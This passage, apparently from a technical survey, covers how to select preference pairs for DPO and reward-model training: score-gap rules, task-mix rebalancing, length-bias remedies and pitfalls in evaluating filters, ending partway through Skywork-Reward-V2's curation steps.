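Qi and colleagues computed the implicit gap for every pair in a dataset, using a public Llama 3 policy tuned with DPO and its untuned version. They kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest values and used them to train other models, with Gemma 2 2B as a reward model and the supervised fine-tuned Tülu 3 8B as a DPO policy. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench and the policies' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

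| Dataset | Reward model: smallest gaps | Random 10% | All pairs | DPO: smallest gaps | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human labels) | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |
| HH-RLHF (human labels) | 70.5 | 68.0 | 71.1 | – | – | – |

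Selecting pairs with small score gaps beat random selection in every comparison. For reward models, though, it beat using the full dataset only on SHP. The Skywork average also obscures a large trade-off. Training on the selected pairs instead of the full set raised accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat comparisons from 68.9% to 77.9% but lowered reasoning accuracy from 83.5% to 61.4%. Reasoning accuracy was lower than with the full set on all four datasets for which it was reported.

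With DPO, training on a random tenth of Skywork beat training on the whole dataset by 1.5 points, so more than half of the 2.4-point gain came from using less data.

Selection and training on Skywork took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for DPO on the full dataset. If training time is proportional to the number of pairs, computing the score gaps took about 70 of those 83 minutes. A developer who needs several training runs can reuse the scores, but for a single run, training on a random tenth of the pairs would take only about 13 minutes.

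Their theoretical argument is that small gaps produce large gradients. The formula is right, but it requires the gap under the model being trained, and their DPO model starts with a gap of zero on every pair. Another model's gap can at best predict which pairs will stay hard. That prediction seems to carry over reasonably well, since three different selector models gave reward models between 74.9% and 75.9% on Skywork.

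### Which of many samples to pair

Lin et al. and Qi et al. selected from existing pairs. A developer who can generate many responses to each prompt has more control and can set the score gap within each pair. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye et al. (2025) drew 200 responses per prompt from the policy and scored them with ArmoRM, a public reward model. For each prompt, they computed the mean µ and standard deviation σ of the scores, then picked the responses with scores nearest to seven points: the minimum, µ−2σ, µ−σ, µ, µ+σ, µ+2σ and the maximum. They ran DPO on each of the 21 possible pairings of these points with four starting models, producing 84 policies.

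Throughout the table, the chosen response is the highest-scoring one, and only the rejected response varies. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. "Base" models had supervised fine-tuning on public chat data, and "Instruct" models are the developers' finished versions.

| Rejected response | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct |
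|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| µ−2σ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| µ−σ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| µ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| µ+σ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| µ+2σ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

All four models did best when the rejected response scored at µ−2σ, which is low but not the lowest. Very small score gaps clearly gave poor results. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, µ−2σ and µ performed similarly, so a developer doesn't have to match µ−2σ exactly.

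Pairing the best sample with the worst, a common practice, works less well when many samples are drawn. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, it scored 45.2% with five samples and 42.0% with 400. Xiao and colleagues suggest that extreme scores are outliers and that the policy overfits to them. Of the six datasets whose training loss they plotted, the one with the most extreme pairs reached the lowest loss but did not produce the best policy.

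They also argue that a large reward gap saturates the loss, but the DPO loss uses the policy's own reward gap, not ArmoRM's. ArmoRM's scores have standard deviations of only 0.004 and 0.010 on their two example prompts, so even the highest and lowest scores would be about 0.06 apart, far too small a gap to saturate the loss. A simpler possibility is that the worst of 200 responses is often broken, and a policy learns little from rejecting text it would hardly ever write.

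For practical use, Xiao and colleagues take the best of all *n* samples as chosen and the worst of five random samples as rejected. Results improved as *n* grew to 200, except for a slight drop after 100 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for µ−2σ, but for normally distributed scores it averages µ−1.16σ, which is closer to the table's µ−σ row. Moving from the µ−2σ row to the µ−σ row lowers scores by half a point or less for the Llama models, but by more than two points for the Mistral models.

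### When the prompt is at fault

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, treat a wide score gap as evidence of a bad prompt. If a prompt is vague or broken, such as a piece of film dialogue with no instruction, it is unclear what the user wants, so some responses will be poor and the scores will spread out. Their method, RIP (Rejecting Instruction Preferences), drops the prompt instead of looking for a better pair.

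RIP started with 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, and used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate 64 responses to each. ArmoRM scored the responses, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses for that prompt. RIP kept a prompt only if its rejected response was above the median for rejected responses in both score and length, and the score gap between its two responses was below the median gap. This left 4,538 prompts.

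| Training prompts | Number | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Rejected response passes on score and length | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| The same, with a small gap | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the two checks on the rejected response. Adding the gap rule raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 0.7 points. Unfiltered prompts did worse at every dataset size that Yu and colleagues tried, so the smaller size of the filtered dataset doesn't explain the improvement. The method also worked for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, whose AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 54.3% to 67.7%.

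Two language models judged 22.9% of the original prompts to be low quality, but only 8.9% of those that RIP kept. Dropping prompts with RIP helped much more than changing the pairs. When Yu and colleagues kept every prompt but replaced the lowest-scoring rejected response with one from the bottom quarter, the average ArmoRM score on validation prompts rose from 0.1830 to 0.1842, compared with 0.1898 for RIP.

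RIP removed every prompt that the researchers had flagged as potentially unsafe, because refusals are usually short and score low. A developer who needs refusal data for safety training should run RIP only on the other prompts.

### Combining the external and implicit gaps

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, addressed the contradiction directly. For a fully trained DPO policy, the implicit gap should equal the external one, so a pair is most useful when the external gap is large and the current implicit gap is still small. Their measure, alignment potential, is the difference between the two sizes:

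$$M_{AP} = |r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)| - |\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)|$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. The absolute value around the implicit gap protects against wrong labels. In one example from the paper, the reward model preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2, while the policy preferred the correct one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed gaps gives 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average for that measure, so the mislabelled pair would look very valuable. Alignment potential gives it 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below its own average of 1.3.

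Huang and colleagues found that training on the top 40% of pairs by this measure worked better than selecting pairs by either gap alone, for both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The subtraction only makes sense if the two gaps have comparable scales. A very small β makes the measure rank pairs almost entirely by the external gap, while a very large β makes it favour small implicit gaps.

### One prompt under each rule

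Suppose a policy writes eight responses to one prompt, in the order A to H:

| Response | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External score | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 4.0 | −1.5 | 3.8 |
| Implicit reward | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −2.6 | 1.4 |

In any pair, the response with the higher external score gets the label chosen. The rules then select:

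| Rule | Pair selected | External gap | Implicit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest external gap | F over G | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Smallest external gap | F over H | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Smallest implicit gap, counting the sign | B over D | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| Best of eight over worst of the first five | F over C | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Largest alignment potential | F over C | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| RIP | F over G, or nothing | 5.5 | 3.7 |

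RIP pairs F as the chosen response with G as the rejected one, and drops the prompt if G scores too low or the gap is too wide for the dataset. The µ−2σ rule would also pick G, because one very low score among eight inflates the standard deviation. The rule needs many more samples to distinguish a poor response from an outlier.

The pair B over D shows the risk in small-gap selection. The reward model narrowly prefers B, while the policy prefers D. Training on the pair corrects the policy's mistake if B really is better, but if D is better, the selection rule has favored a pair with the wrong label.

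### Why the advice conflicts

Pairs with small gaps include both subtle true differences and wrong labels, in proportions that depend on how clean the data is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and half of these fall among the 100 pairs with the smallest gaps. Keeping only those 100 pairs raises the error rate from 10% to 50%. The SHP results may reflect this effect. Keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps gave a reward model with 70.6% accuracy, but keeping only the smallest 5% gave 62.8%. That 5% still contains about 19,000 pairs, more than twice the number that gave 75.9% on Skywork, so a shortage of data probably didn't cause the drop. Labels should therefore be checked independently before small-gap pairs are selected.

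The model used to score the pairs also matters. On HH-RLHF, Lin and colleagues found that reward models trained on the smallest-gap pairs fell below 50% accuracy, while Qi and colleagues kept the smallest-gap pairs from the same dataset and did better than random selection. The two studies used different base models and tests, but they also used different scorers. Lin and colleagues' scorer had already been trained on these labels, so the pairs it still couldn't separate are likely to be ambiguous or to conflict with the rest of the data. Qi and colleagues used a policy from another source, so their small gaps reflect more of what is difficult for that policy.

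*Less is More* (2025) found a weak correlation between external and implicit gaps, but a strong one between the implicit gaps of 1B and 3B models. It also found that pairs with the widest gap under one strong reward model could be ambiguous under another with a similar benchmark score. A report of keeping "large-gap pairs" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the scorer.

Findings about score gaps can also seem to conflict because some rules choose responses and others choose prompts. Xiao and colleagues found small gaps harmful, while RIP selects for them. But RIP always pairs the best of 64 responses with the worst, and if a prompt's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, those two are about 4.7σ apart. A small gap in RIP therefore means that σ is small and the model answers the prompt consistently. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the worst small-gap pairs came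 from choosing two responses to the same prompt that scored within σ of each other. The findings can both be true, so a filter can favor prompts with consistent answers and then pair two clearly different responses to each.

Score-gap thresholds don't transfer between datasets. *ξ-DPO* (2026) found that keeping the same fraction of two datasets could require very different numerical margins, so a percentile cutoff transfers more easily. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raising the minimum rating gap from one to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815 and increased the share of chosen responses written by the teacher model from about 30% to between 35% and 38%. Comparing the filtered set with a random subset of the same size shows whether the gap itself mattered.

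Reward models and policies may also need different pairs. For DPO, Qi and colleagues' selected pairs matched or beat the full data, but for reward models they usually did worse. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) derives that choosing the best of more samples widens every gap in the underlying reward, which makes that reward easier to learn. But Xiao and colleagues' policies got worse when the highest- and lowest-scoring responses were drawn from more samples. Obvious failures, like the blank replies discussed earlier, may be more useful to a reward model than to a DPO policy. No experiment covered here trained both kinds of model on the same range of external gaps with synthetic labels. Until one does, a reward model's training set should keep some pairs from every part of that range.

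## Balancing prompts, tasks and response length

Filters change the mix of tasks in a dataset because tasks differ in how often judges agree, how far apart the scores are and how long the responses are. RIP, for example, removed every prompt flagged as potentially unsafe. Usually the shift is less extreme. The table shows how three filters affect 10,000 hypothetical pairs.

| Task | Start | After agreement filter | After score cutoff | After length cap | Share at start | Share at end |
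|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,440 | 1,080 | 20% | 33.5% |
| Coding | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,360 | 1,020 | 20% | 31.7% |
| Information | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 900 | 40% | 28.0% |
| Creative writing | 2,000 | 1,100 | 550 | 220 | 20% | 6.8% |

The survival rates multiply. Creative writing keeps 55%, then 50%, then 40% of its pairs, which leaves 11%, while mathematics keeps 54%.

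Real filters have similar side effects. In an audit by Djuhera and colleagues, a judge rated more than 75% of prompts good or excellent in four datasets but only about 65% in HelpSteer, so a quality filter removes a larger share of HelpSteer. Their reward model also gave higher average scores to responses to harder and better-written prompts, so a cutoff on the chosen response's score partly selects for those prompts.

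### Tags, shares and quotas

Correcting the mix takes four steps:

1. Tag every prompt by task, difficulty and quality. Djuhera and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B do this, with 12 task categories and scales from "very easy" to "very hard" and from "very poor" to "excellent".
2. Compute each task's share before and after filtering.
3. Flag any task whose share has fallen below $(1-\tau)$ times its original share, where $\tau$ is the loss one is willing to tolerate.
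4. Refill the flagged tasks from the pairs that the filters removed, loosening one rule at a time.

In the example, with $\tau$ = 0.2, the minimum share is 32% for information and 16% for creative writing, so both are flagged. If the developer keeps the 2,100 mathematics and coding pairs, those must make up the other 52%, for a total of about 4,038 pairs. The developer then has to restore 392 information pairs and 426 creative writing pairs.

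Setting the cutoff within each task avoids some of this work. Keeping the top 75% of scores in every task leaves each task's share unchanged and requires fewer comparisons between scores on very different prompts, which have no common zero. This doesn't help with yes-or-no rules such as judge agreement. For those, it seems best to relax the prompt quality rules first and the label check last, since a model can still learn from a pair with a slightly vague prompt, while a wrong label trains it to prefer the worse response.

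### Three versions of UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues followed roughly this procedure to build UltraMix from their five audited datasets. The largest of the five, the Tülu 3 preference data, has 272,898 pairs and gave the best DPO results, so they used it as the baseline.

| Version | Rule |
|---|---|
| 170,000 pairs | Keep pairs with a good or excellent prompt that is harder than "very easy", if the reward model backs the label. In each dataset, drop the quarter with the lowest chosen scores (the lowest 80% in the code-only set). Remove repeated prompts. |
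| 187,000 pairs | Add 17,000 pairs, mainly to strengthen mathematics and coding. |
| 190,000 pairs | Add 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with scores above the 70th percentile, allowing prompts rated only "average". |

They tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on each version. The averages cover 14 benchmarks.

| Score | Tülu 3 data | 170,000 | 187,000 | 190,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, average | 53.96 | 54.16 | 55.36 | 56.04 |
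| Llama, IFEval | 80.35 | 79.38 | 80.19 | 81.13 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 67.24 | 65.61 | 68.06 | 69.05 |
| Qwen, average | 59.56 | 60.48 | 61.62 | 62.05 |
| Qwen, IFEval | 78.04 | 77.28 | 78.67 | 79.88 |
| Qwen, HumanEval | 80.49 | 78.05 | 81.10 | 82.27 |

The first version's small gain on Llama came from two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBH, which rose by more than four points each. The other 12 fell by half a point on average. Instruction-following scores (IFEval) fell for both models. Filtering on quality alone also lowered them, to 79.74 for Llama and 77.70 for Qwen.

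The 17,000 added pairs recovered most of that loss on Llama and all of it on Qwen. IFEval scores rose by about another point in the version that readmitted average-quality prompts. The final version beat the Tülu 3 data on six other models by 1.1 to 1.9 points, whereas the first version did worse than the Tülu 3 data on two of them.

### What the single filters did

Each filter on its own did worse than the unfiltered Tülu 3 data:

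| Training pairs | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 data, unfiltered | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Five datasets, label check only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Five datasets, prompt quality only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Five datasets, quality and task rules without the label check | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| Full recipe, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Djuhera and colleagues conclude that the filters work only in combination, but another of their experiments complicates that conclusion. When they applied the label check to each dataset separately, the average score rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points in all ten combinations of dataset and model. With the Tülu 3 data, Llama averaged 54.94 and Qwen 60.48, which is better than the 170,000-pair UltraMix on Llama and tied with it on Qwen.

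The weaker datasets that pooling brings in, rather than the label check, probably hurt the pooled set. They include more than 55,000 code pairs that the full recipe cuts heavily. The ablation doesn't include a run on the unfiltered pool, which would show how much damage pooling does. For a developer with a single good dataset, checking the labels seems to give most of the benefit for much less work.

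### Size and composition changed together

UltraMix's final version has 30% fewer pairs than the Tülu 3 data, so more data can't explain its better results. Less training might explain some of the difference, because the Llama and Qwen runs made one pass with 128 pairs per update, or about 2,130 updates on the Tülu 3 data and 1,480 on UltraMix. Across the three UltraMix versions, the number of pairs grows as the mix changes. Comparing random subsets of equal size would separate the effect of the mix from that of the number of pairs.

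The composition itself is uncertain, because the paper gives two task breakdowns that don't match:

| Share of pairs | Tülu 3 data | 170,000 | 187,000 | 190,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information, main text | 48.6% | 28.5% | 33.4% | 38.7% |
| Information, appendix | 38.3% | 31.4% | 31.8% | 32.7% |
| Mathematics, main text | 5.3% | 24.8% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| Mathematics, appendix | 16.7% | 18.6% | 19.3% | 19.0% |

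The appendix figures are easier to believe. In the main text, the last step adds about 11,000 information pairs, although the whole dataset grew by only 3,000. In the appendix, the same step adds about 2,700.

The appendix also describes the 17,000 added pairs differently, as high-scoring pairs from all five datasets rather than mathematics and code. Its breakdown implies that only about 7,200 of the added pairs were mathematics or coding. The last step added a net 3,000 pairs, but the shares by source imply that it added about 11,700 Tülu 3 pairs and removed about 8,800 UltraFeedback pairs, probably because deduplication kept a different copy of the same prompt.

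If the appendix is right, IFEval ended above the baseline even though information requests never regained their original share, which is a reason to doubt any precise quota. Checking for tasks that have nearly vanished is still worthwhile, since it takes almost no compute once the prompts have tags.

### More prompts don't always mean more skill

*Olmo 3* started with 100,000 prompts drawn almost uniformly, then tried replacing half of them with prompts from a single domain. When that domain was coding, coding scores fell. *Olmo 3* attributes this to the contrast between the two responses in each pair, which the number of prompts in a domain doesn't determine. If both generators solve a coding problem equally well, more such problems add little. A domain quota should therefore count pairs with a real difference in quality rather than prompts.

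The developers wrote nine candidate mixes by hand, compared them with uniform sampling and kept the best. Early on, they had also capped prompts from WildChat at 35%, apparently because of what they saw when reading them.

The best dataset size also depended on the task. With strong-over-weak pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still rising at that point. The developers therefore tuned dataset size together with the learning rate. These results are for DPO, and the same limit probably doesn't apply to reward models, since Skywork's was trained on 26 million pairs.

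### How length gets into the labels

Chosen responses become longer than rejected ones in two ways. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and in pairs labelled by model size, the larger model often writes more. Curci and colleagues measured both kinds of dataset:

| Pairs | Chosen response is longer | Median difference, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many generators and a judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
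| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 |

The share in the middle column is also the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer response, apart from ties. It should be computed for each task and source, along with the median and extremes of the length difference.

Chosen and rejected responses can have similar average lengths even when the longer response usually wins. Geng and colleagues report averages of 443.9 tokens for chosen and 441.3 for rejected responses in the Tülu 3 data, but these figures don't show how often the chosen response is longer. If it were 50 tokens longer in 80% of pairs and 200 tokens shorter in the rest, the averages would be equal, yet the longer response would win 80% of the time. Weak generators can easily produce this pattern. In Geng and colleagues' own weak-model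 pairs, the rejected responses were often longer, which they attribute to small models repeating themselves until they hit the token limit.

Another check for length bias, when each prompt has several candidates, is to count how often the longest wins. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic dataset, did this for 5,000 prompts with five candidates each. The longest response won 30.8% of the time, against 20% by chance, and the correlation between length and reward was 0.31. Chosen responses were only 7.5% longer on average. The paper calls the effect mild, which seems fair, but a reward model could still learn to favor longer responses.

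### Olmo 3's length cap

The Olmo 3 developers kept a chat or multi-turn pair only if its two responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. Without a filter, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the strong-over-weak pairs, and the length imbalance was about as large in the judged pairs. They set no limit for other tasks. They tried several cutoffs, picked the best model at each cutoff, and chose among those models by reading responses and plotting performance against length.

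The cap made responses much shorter and lowered scores on benchmarks that reward long answers, particularly the mathematics tests AIME and MATH. The developers accepted the lower scores because their staff almost always preferred the model with shorter responses in informal tests.

*Olmo 3* reports that, after reinforcement learning, the length-controlled model outperformed one that had scored higher after DPO. It also improved more steadily, while the other showed earlier signs of instability. The suggested reason is that training of the 7B model limited responses to about 8,000 tokens, so a concise model could fit more reasoning within the limit. This is a conjecture, and a longer limit might remove the advantage. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose a preference dataset by scores taken straight after DPO if more training follows.

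Pairs with small length differences can also work better when the goal is longer responses. *Thinking Preference Optimization* (2025) always labels long reasoning as chosen and short reasoning as rejected. It compared three sets of 1,000 pairs, and the set with the smallest length differences produced the best policy overall.

### Capping, matching and correcting the loss

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
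|---|---|---|
| Cap the difference | Pairs with very unequal lengths | The chosen response can still be slightly longer in most pairs |
| Match the lengths | The overall link between length and label | Links within a task, unless each task is matched separately |
| Correct the loss | An assumed effect of length on the score | The imbalance in the data |

Matching discards pairs to make the length differences symmetric. If the chosen response is 40 to 49 tokens longer in 300 pairs and 40 to 49 tokens shorter in 100, matching keeps all of the 100 and a random 100 of the 300. This is wasteful when the imbalance is large, and at most about 26% of the Gemma pairs above would remain. Giving each of the 300 pairs in the example a weight of one-third balances the lengths equally well without deleting anything.

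In DPO, the simplest correction to the loss divides each log-probability ratio by the response's length in tokens, $|y|$:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

If an update raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, the total log-probability rises by 4 for a chosen response of 400 tokens and by 1 for one of 100 tokens. Ordinary DPO uses these totals, so the update improves its objective more for the longer response. Dividing by length makes both increases 0.01.

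This removes an arithmetical advantage, but length still predicts the label. Curci and colleagues used this loss and still got poor results from the Qwen and Gemma pairs, and the Olmo 3 developers used it but still needed a cap. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested two other corrections over repeated rounds of tuning, a length penalty on the reward and a length term in the DPO loss, and found that neither shortened responses by much.

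### Tests on reward models

For a reward model, the length of a pair matters less than the difference between its two responses. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) divided 30,000 pairs into four groups by response length and trained reward models on each group. Models that output a score performed about equally well whichever group they trained on, while models that write out a judgment did better after training on longer responses. Selecting long pairs also brings little benefit. Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on the longest tenth of the Skywork pairs and got 73.0% on RewardBench, compared with 71.9% for a random tenth and 75.9% for the tenth with the smallest implicit gaps.

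*A Long Way to Go* (2023) tested length matching on human and synthetic data by making the length differences symmetric in bins of 10 before training reward models. On Stack Exchange questions, this lowered the correlation between reward and length while accuracy stayed above chance. Policies trained against the new reward model wrote shorter responses that evaluators preferred. On the synthetic RLCD pairs, the correlation stayed strong despite the matching. Other features of those pairs may have correlated with length, so for synthetic data, one should measure the correlation between reward and length again after training.

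Corrections to the reward-model loss take a different route. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines length-balanced sampling with a term $\rho \cdot \mathrm{len}(y)$ in the loss. One simple form adds this term to each score during training and drops it afterwards:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)+\rho\,[\mathrm{len}(y_c)-\mathrm{len}(y_r)]\big)$$

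With $\rho$ = 0.005, a chosen response that is 200 tokens longer starts with an advantage of 1.0, so training puts less pressure on the reward model to favor length. But the correction assumes that each extra token has the same effect on every prompt, which is unlikely to hold for both a proof and a greeting. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) found that a more flexible correction, which discourages the reward model from depending on length at all, led to better policies than a plain length penalty.

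Correcting for length bias can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) gave reward models a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer to the same school mathematics question. The older DeBERTa model rewarded verbosity, but some of the strongest recent models penalised it. The paper reasonably aims for reward models that can still consider length in some cases but don't prefer a wrong answer because of length alone.

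A length penalty can also introduce other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B against a Skywork reward model and subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. Responses got shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither changed without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. The pattern held over four random seeds. They applied the penalty during policy training, not to the preference pairs, so the result doesn't show that capping or matching has the same side effect. It does show that shorter responses alone don't make a remedy successful.

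None of these works compares a cap, matched lengths and a corrected loss on the same synthetic pairs for a reward model. Anyone running that comparison should report accuracy separately for pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where it is shorter, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) did. Its correction lowered accuracy on the first group, raised it on the second and slightly lowered overall accuracy. Overall accuracy can mislead if the test set has the same length imbalance as the training data. For example, if the chosen response is longer in 80% of test pairs, a reward model that gets 90% of those and 40% of the others right scores 80% overall. A model that gets 80% and 70% right scores 78% but depends far less on length.

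## Testing whether a filter improved the reward model

To find out whether a filter improved a reward model, a developer has to train reward models with and without the filter and test them on labels the filter did not affect. Many of the experiments described so far did not meet this standard because they tuned only a policy or had no random control.

### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a filter keeps 70,000 of 100,000 pairs. Four training sets separate the possible reasons for a change in accuracy:

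| Training set | Pairs | What a comparison with the filtered set shows |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 70,000 | – |
| Unfiltered | 100,000 | Whether the filter is worth using at all |
| Random subset | 70,000 | Whether the choice of pairs mattered, or only their number |
| Random subset with the filtered set's task mix | 70,000 | Whether the filter did more than change the mix |

Every run should start from the same base model, because changing the base model can shift scores more than most filters do. When Liu and colleagues trained several base models on the same 26 million Skywork pairs, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks and Qwen3 8B averaged 79.3.

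The number of updates should match too. With 256 pairs per update, one pass takes 391 updates on the full set and 273 on each subset. A second run on the full set, planned for 273 updates, shows whether longer training explains its result. One pass isn't always best. Of the 18 best reward models that *RewardBench 2* reports from its own training runs, eight were trained for two passes. A developer who tunes the learning rate or the number of passes should run the same search on each training set.

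Each configuration also needs several seeds, which set random choices such as the order of the pairs. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between single runs of two configurations has a standard error of 0.7 points. Averaging three runs of each configuration lowers it to 0.4. Drawing a new random subset for each seed helps because one subset may be unusually good or bad.

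### Two ways to see a gain that isn't there

A common mistake is to filter the whole dataset before setting aside the test pairs. Suppose a reward model is right on 85% of the clear pairs, which make up 70% of the test set, and on 55% of the unclear pairs, which make up the rest. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 55% = 76%. If the filter removes exactly the unclear pairs, accuracy rises to 85% with no change in the reward model. A comparison should therefore use the same test pairs for every reward model.

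Cleaning the test set is still worthwhile if done once, before any comparison. *PADMÉ* (2026), which creates pairs for testing judges of AI agents, compared its synthetic labels with the majority vote of three people. Filtering raised agreement from 73.3% to 84.6%. If each test label is right with probability $L$, independently of the reward models' errors, the measured difference in accuracy between two models is the true difference times $2L-1$. Using these agreement rates as $L$, a true gain of 5 points would be measured as 2.3 points with the original labels and 3.5 points with the filtered ones. The people's average confidence in their votes rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2, so the filter doesn't seem to have worked mainly by keeping easy pairs.

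Small gains can also be due to chance. With 1,000 test pairs and 75% accuracy, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 1000}$, or about 1.4 percentage points, so a rise to 76% is little evidence of an improvement.

Comparing two reward models pair by pair is more precise than comparing their overall scores, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If only the filtered model is right on 60 of 1,000 test pairs and only the control is right on another 40, the gain is 2 points with a standard error of 1.0. Training with more seeds doesn't reduce this error, because every run is scored on the same test pairs. Scores on subsets of a benchmark are noisier. RewardBench 2 has only 183 mathematics prompts, so a score of 70% on them has a standard error of 3.4 points.

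### Test labels from the same judge

If the judge that filtered the training pairs also labels the test pairs, a reward model can gain accuracy by learning the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge picks the worse answer in 100 of 1,000 test pairs because it is longer. If filtering leads the reward model to copy 40 more of these mistakes, its measured accuracy rises by 4 points while its true accuracy falls by 4.

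Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a closely related problem in policies in *Preference Leakage*. Preference leakage occurs when a judge inflates a student model's scores because the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The same three models also judged the students against one another.

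Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate of generator $i$'s student when model $j$ is the judge. For two generators, the leakage score is

$$\mathrm{PLS} = \frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right), \qquad A_i = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}, \quad A_j = \frac{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}{2}$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%.

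With Mistral 7B as the student, and GPT-4o and Gemini as the pair of generators, leakage depended on how closely the judge was related to the generator:

| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The generator had learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias wasn't universal, as the score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero. The judges also couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it is related to a model won't detect the problem. Style seems to be part of the cause. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

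These figures come from supervised fine-tuning, where the student copies the generator's text. In a DPO experiment where GPT-4o and Gemini supplied the preference labels, the score was only 5.2%. The DPO setup is closer to the situation here, although Li and colleagues did not test reward models. The effect might be larger for a reward model than for a DPO policy, since a reward model is trained directly on the judge's verdict.

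The safest test labels come from people, answer keys, program tests or errors inserted on purpose. If an AI judge is the only option, it should come from a different model family than the judge used for filtering. Even judges from different companies can make the same errors, as the grammar study showed.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 chose its pairs

In Skywork-Reward-V2, the largest study of filtering for reward models, Liu and colleagues curated 40 million public pairs in two stages and kept 26 million. More than 99% of the pairs had prompts or responses written by AI models.

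The first stage covered about a million pairs and ran for eight rounds. Language models began by describing each pair: its type of task, how objective and how controversial it was, the qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging it. People then labelled a "gold" set with the help of search engines, code execution and AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves. Each round then had three steps:

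1. Train a reward model on the "silver" pairs, which have AI labels, and test it on the gold pairs.
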